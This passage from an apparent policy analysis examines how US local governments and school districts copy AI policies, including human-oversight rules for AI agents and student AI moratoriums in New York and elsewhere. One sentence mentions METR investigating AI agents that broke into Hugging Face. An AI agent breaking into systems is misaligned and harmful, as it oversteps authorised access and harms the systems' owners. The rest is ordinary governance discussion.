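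This is probably the clearest case of places learning from failure elsewhere. All the customers had the same supplier, so a finding about how it handled one town's data was direct evidence about how it handled the others'. With a disclosure clause, towns would have to guess whether a problem elsewhere would carry over to them. Exposure may also have turned state legislators away from Workday's model bill on hiring software, though the evidence for this is weaker. The Parabola Center explicitly takes lessons for schools from the campaigns against surveillance cameras and data centres, so the tactics have spread beyond police contracts.

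### Rules written for chatbots, applied to agents

The usual duty to review AI output depends on an employee reading an answer before deciding what to do with it. But an AI agent can send an email or change a record itself, so the employee may have no chance to review the action first.

Few local bodies seem to have rewritten their policies for AI agents, though some have clauses broad enough to cover them on paper. Seattle prohibits using AI with no human oversight, and Austin requires human review and oversight for all AI use. But suppose an agent takes 300 steps to update a permit database. If a clerk spends ten seconds checking each step, the checks take 50 minutes and she may save no time. If she only approves the task at the start, she has arguably overseen it, but she won't see if a step overwrites the wrong file. A revised rule would have to specify which actions need separate approval,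 such as deleting records, paying money or writing to a resident.

People have begun to cite incidents involving AI agents in local debates, though not always where they are relevant. When New York announced its moratorium, state legislator Jo Anne Simon cited a report on OpenAI's models by METR, an independent evaluator that had investigated the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The moratorium covers tutors and chatbots for children, which pose quite different risks. Teachers and other staff are much more likely than children to use agents, and Samuels said at the same press conference that the guidance for teachers hadn't changed since March.

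Guidelines that officials can amend quickly, like Lebanon's, are probably the best tool a small government has here, because suppliers can add agent features to software that staff already use. But the guidelines only help if somebody notices the new feature, and in many places nobody will notice until there is an accident.

### Can a reversal be emulation?

Local bodies can copy each other in dropping a policy as much as in adopting one. The school bans of 2022 and 2023 spread within weeks and soon fell out of favour, as fads do. The moratoriums of 2026 have a stronger basis, since pupils and teachers have had more than three years to use AI tools. But nobody has yet measured what a moratorium does, so a district that adopts one this winter because New York did can't be responding to evidence of its effects on learning.

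A district that adopts similar restrictions could still be learning something about politics. Superintendents can see that parents welcomed the restrictions and that both cities are managing to run their schools. They might also have reached the same conclusion independently, since parents' worries about screens have been growing nationwide. Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, notes that seven states, some Republican and some Democratic, enacted laws on school devices and digital tools in their latest sessions. Even if many districts made similar decisions after September, that wouldn't show that New York had caused them.

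A pause can also be sensible before any results arrive, if waiting does little harm. The Parabola Center argues that AI products become difficult to remove once schools depend on them, which favours pausing early. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education non-profit Digital Promise, sees more harm in waiting. He told Klein that New York's move felt like a "knee-jerk reaction", and that richer children would learn to use AI at home while poorer ones lost their chance at school. The two disagree partly about how much children lose by waiting a year, and the city's pilots won't settle that for younger children because they run only in high schools.

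Other districts could show that they are learning from New York's findings by loosening strict rules if the high school pilots go well, or tightening permissive ones if the pilots go badly. Chicago's pledge leaves little room for that, because a board that kept it would still have its moratorium more than two years after New York is due to publish its recommendations.
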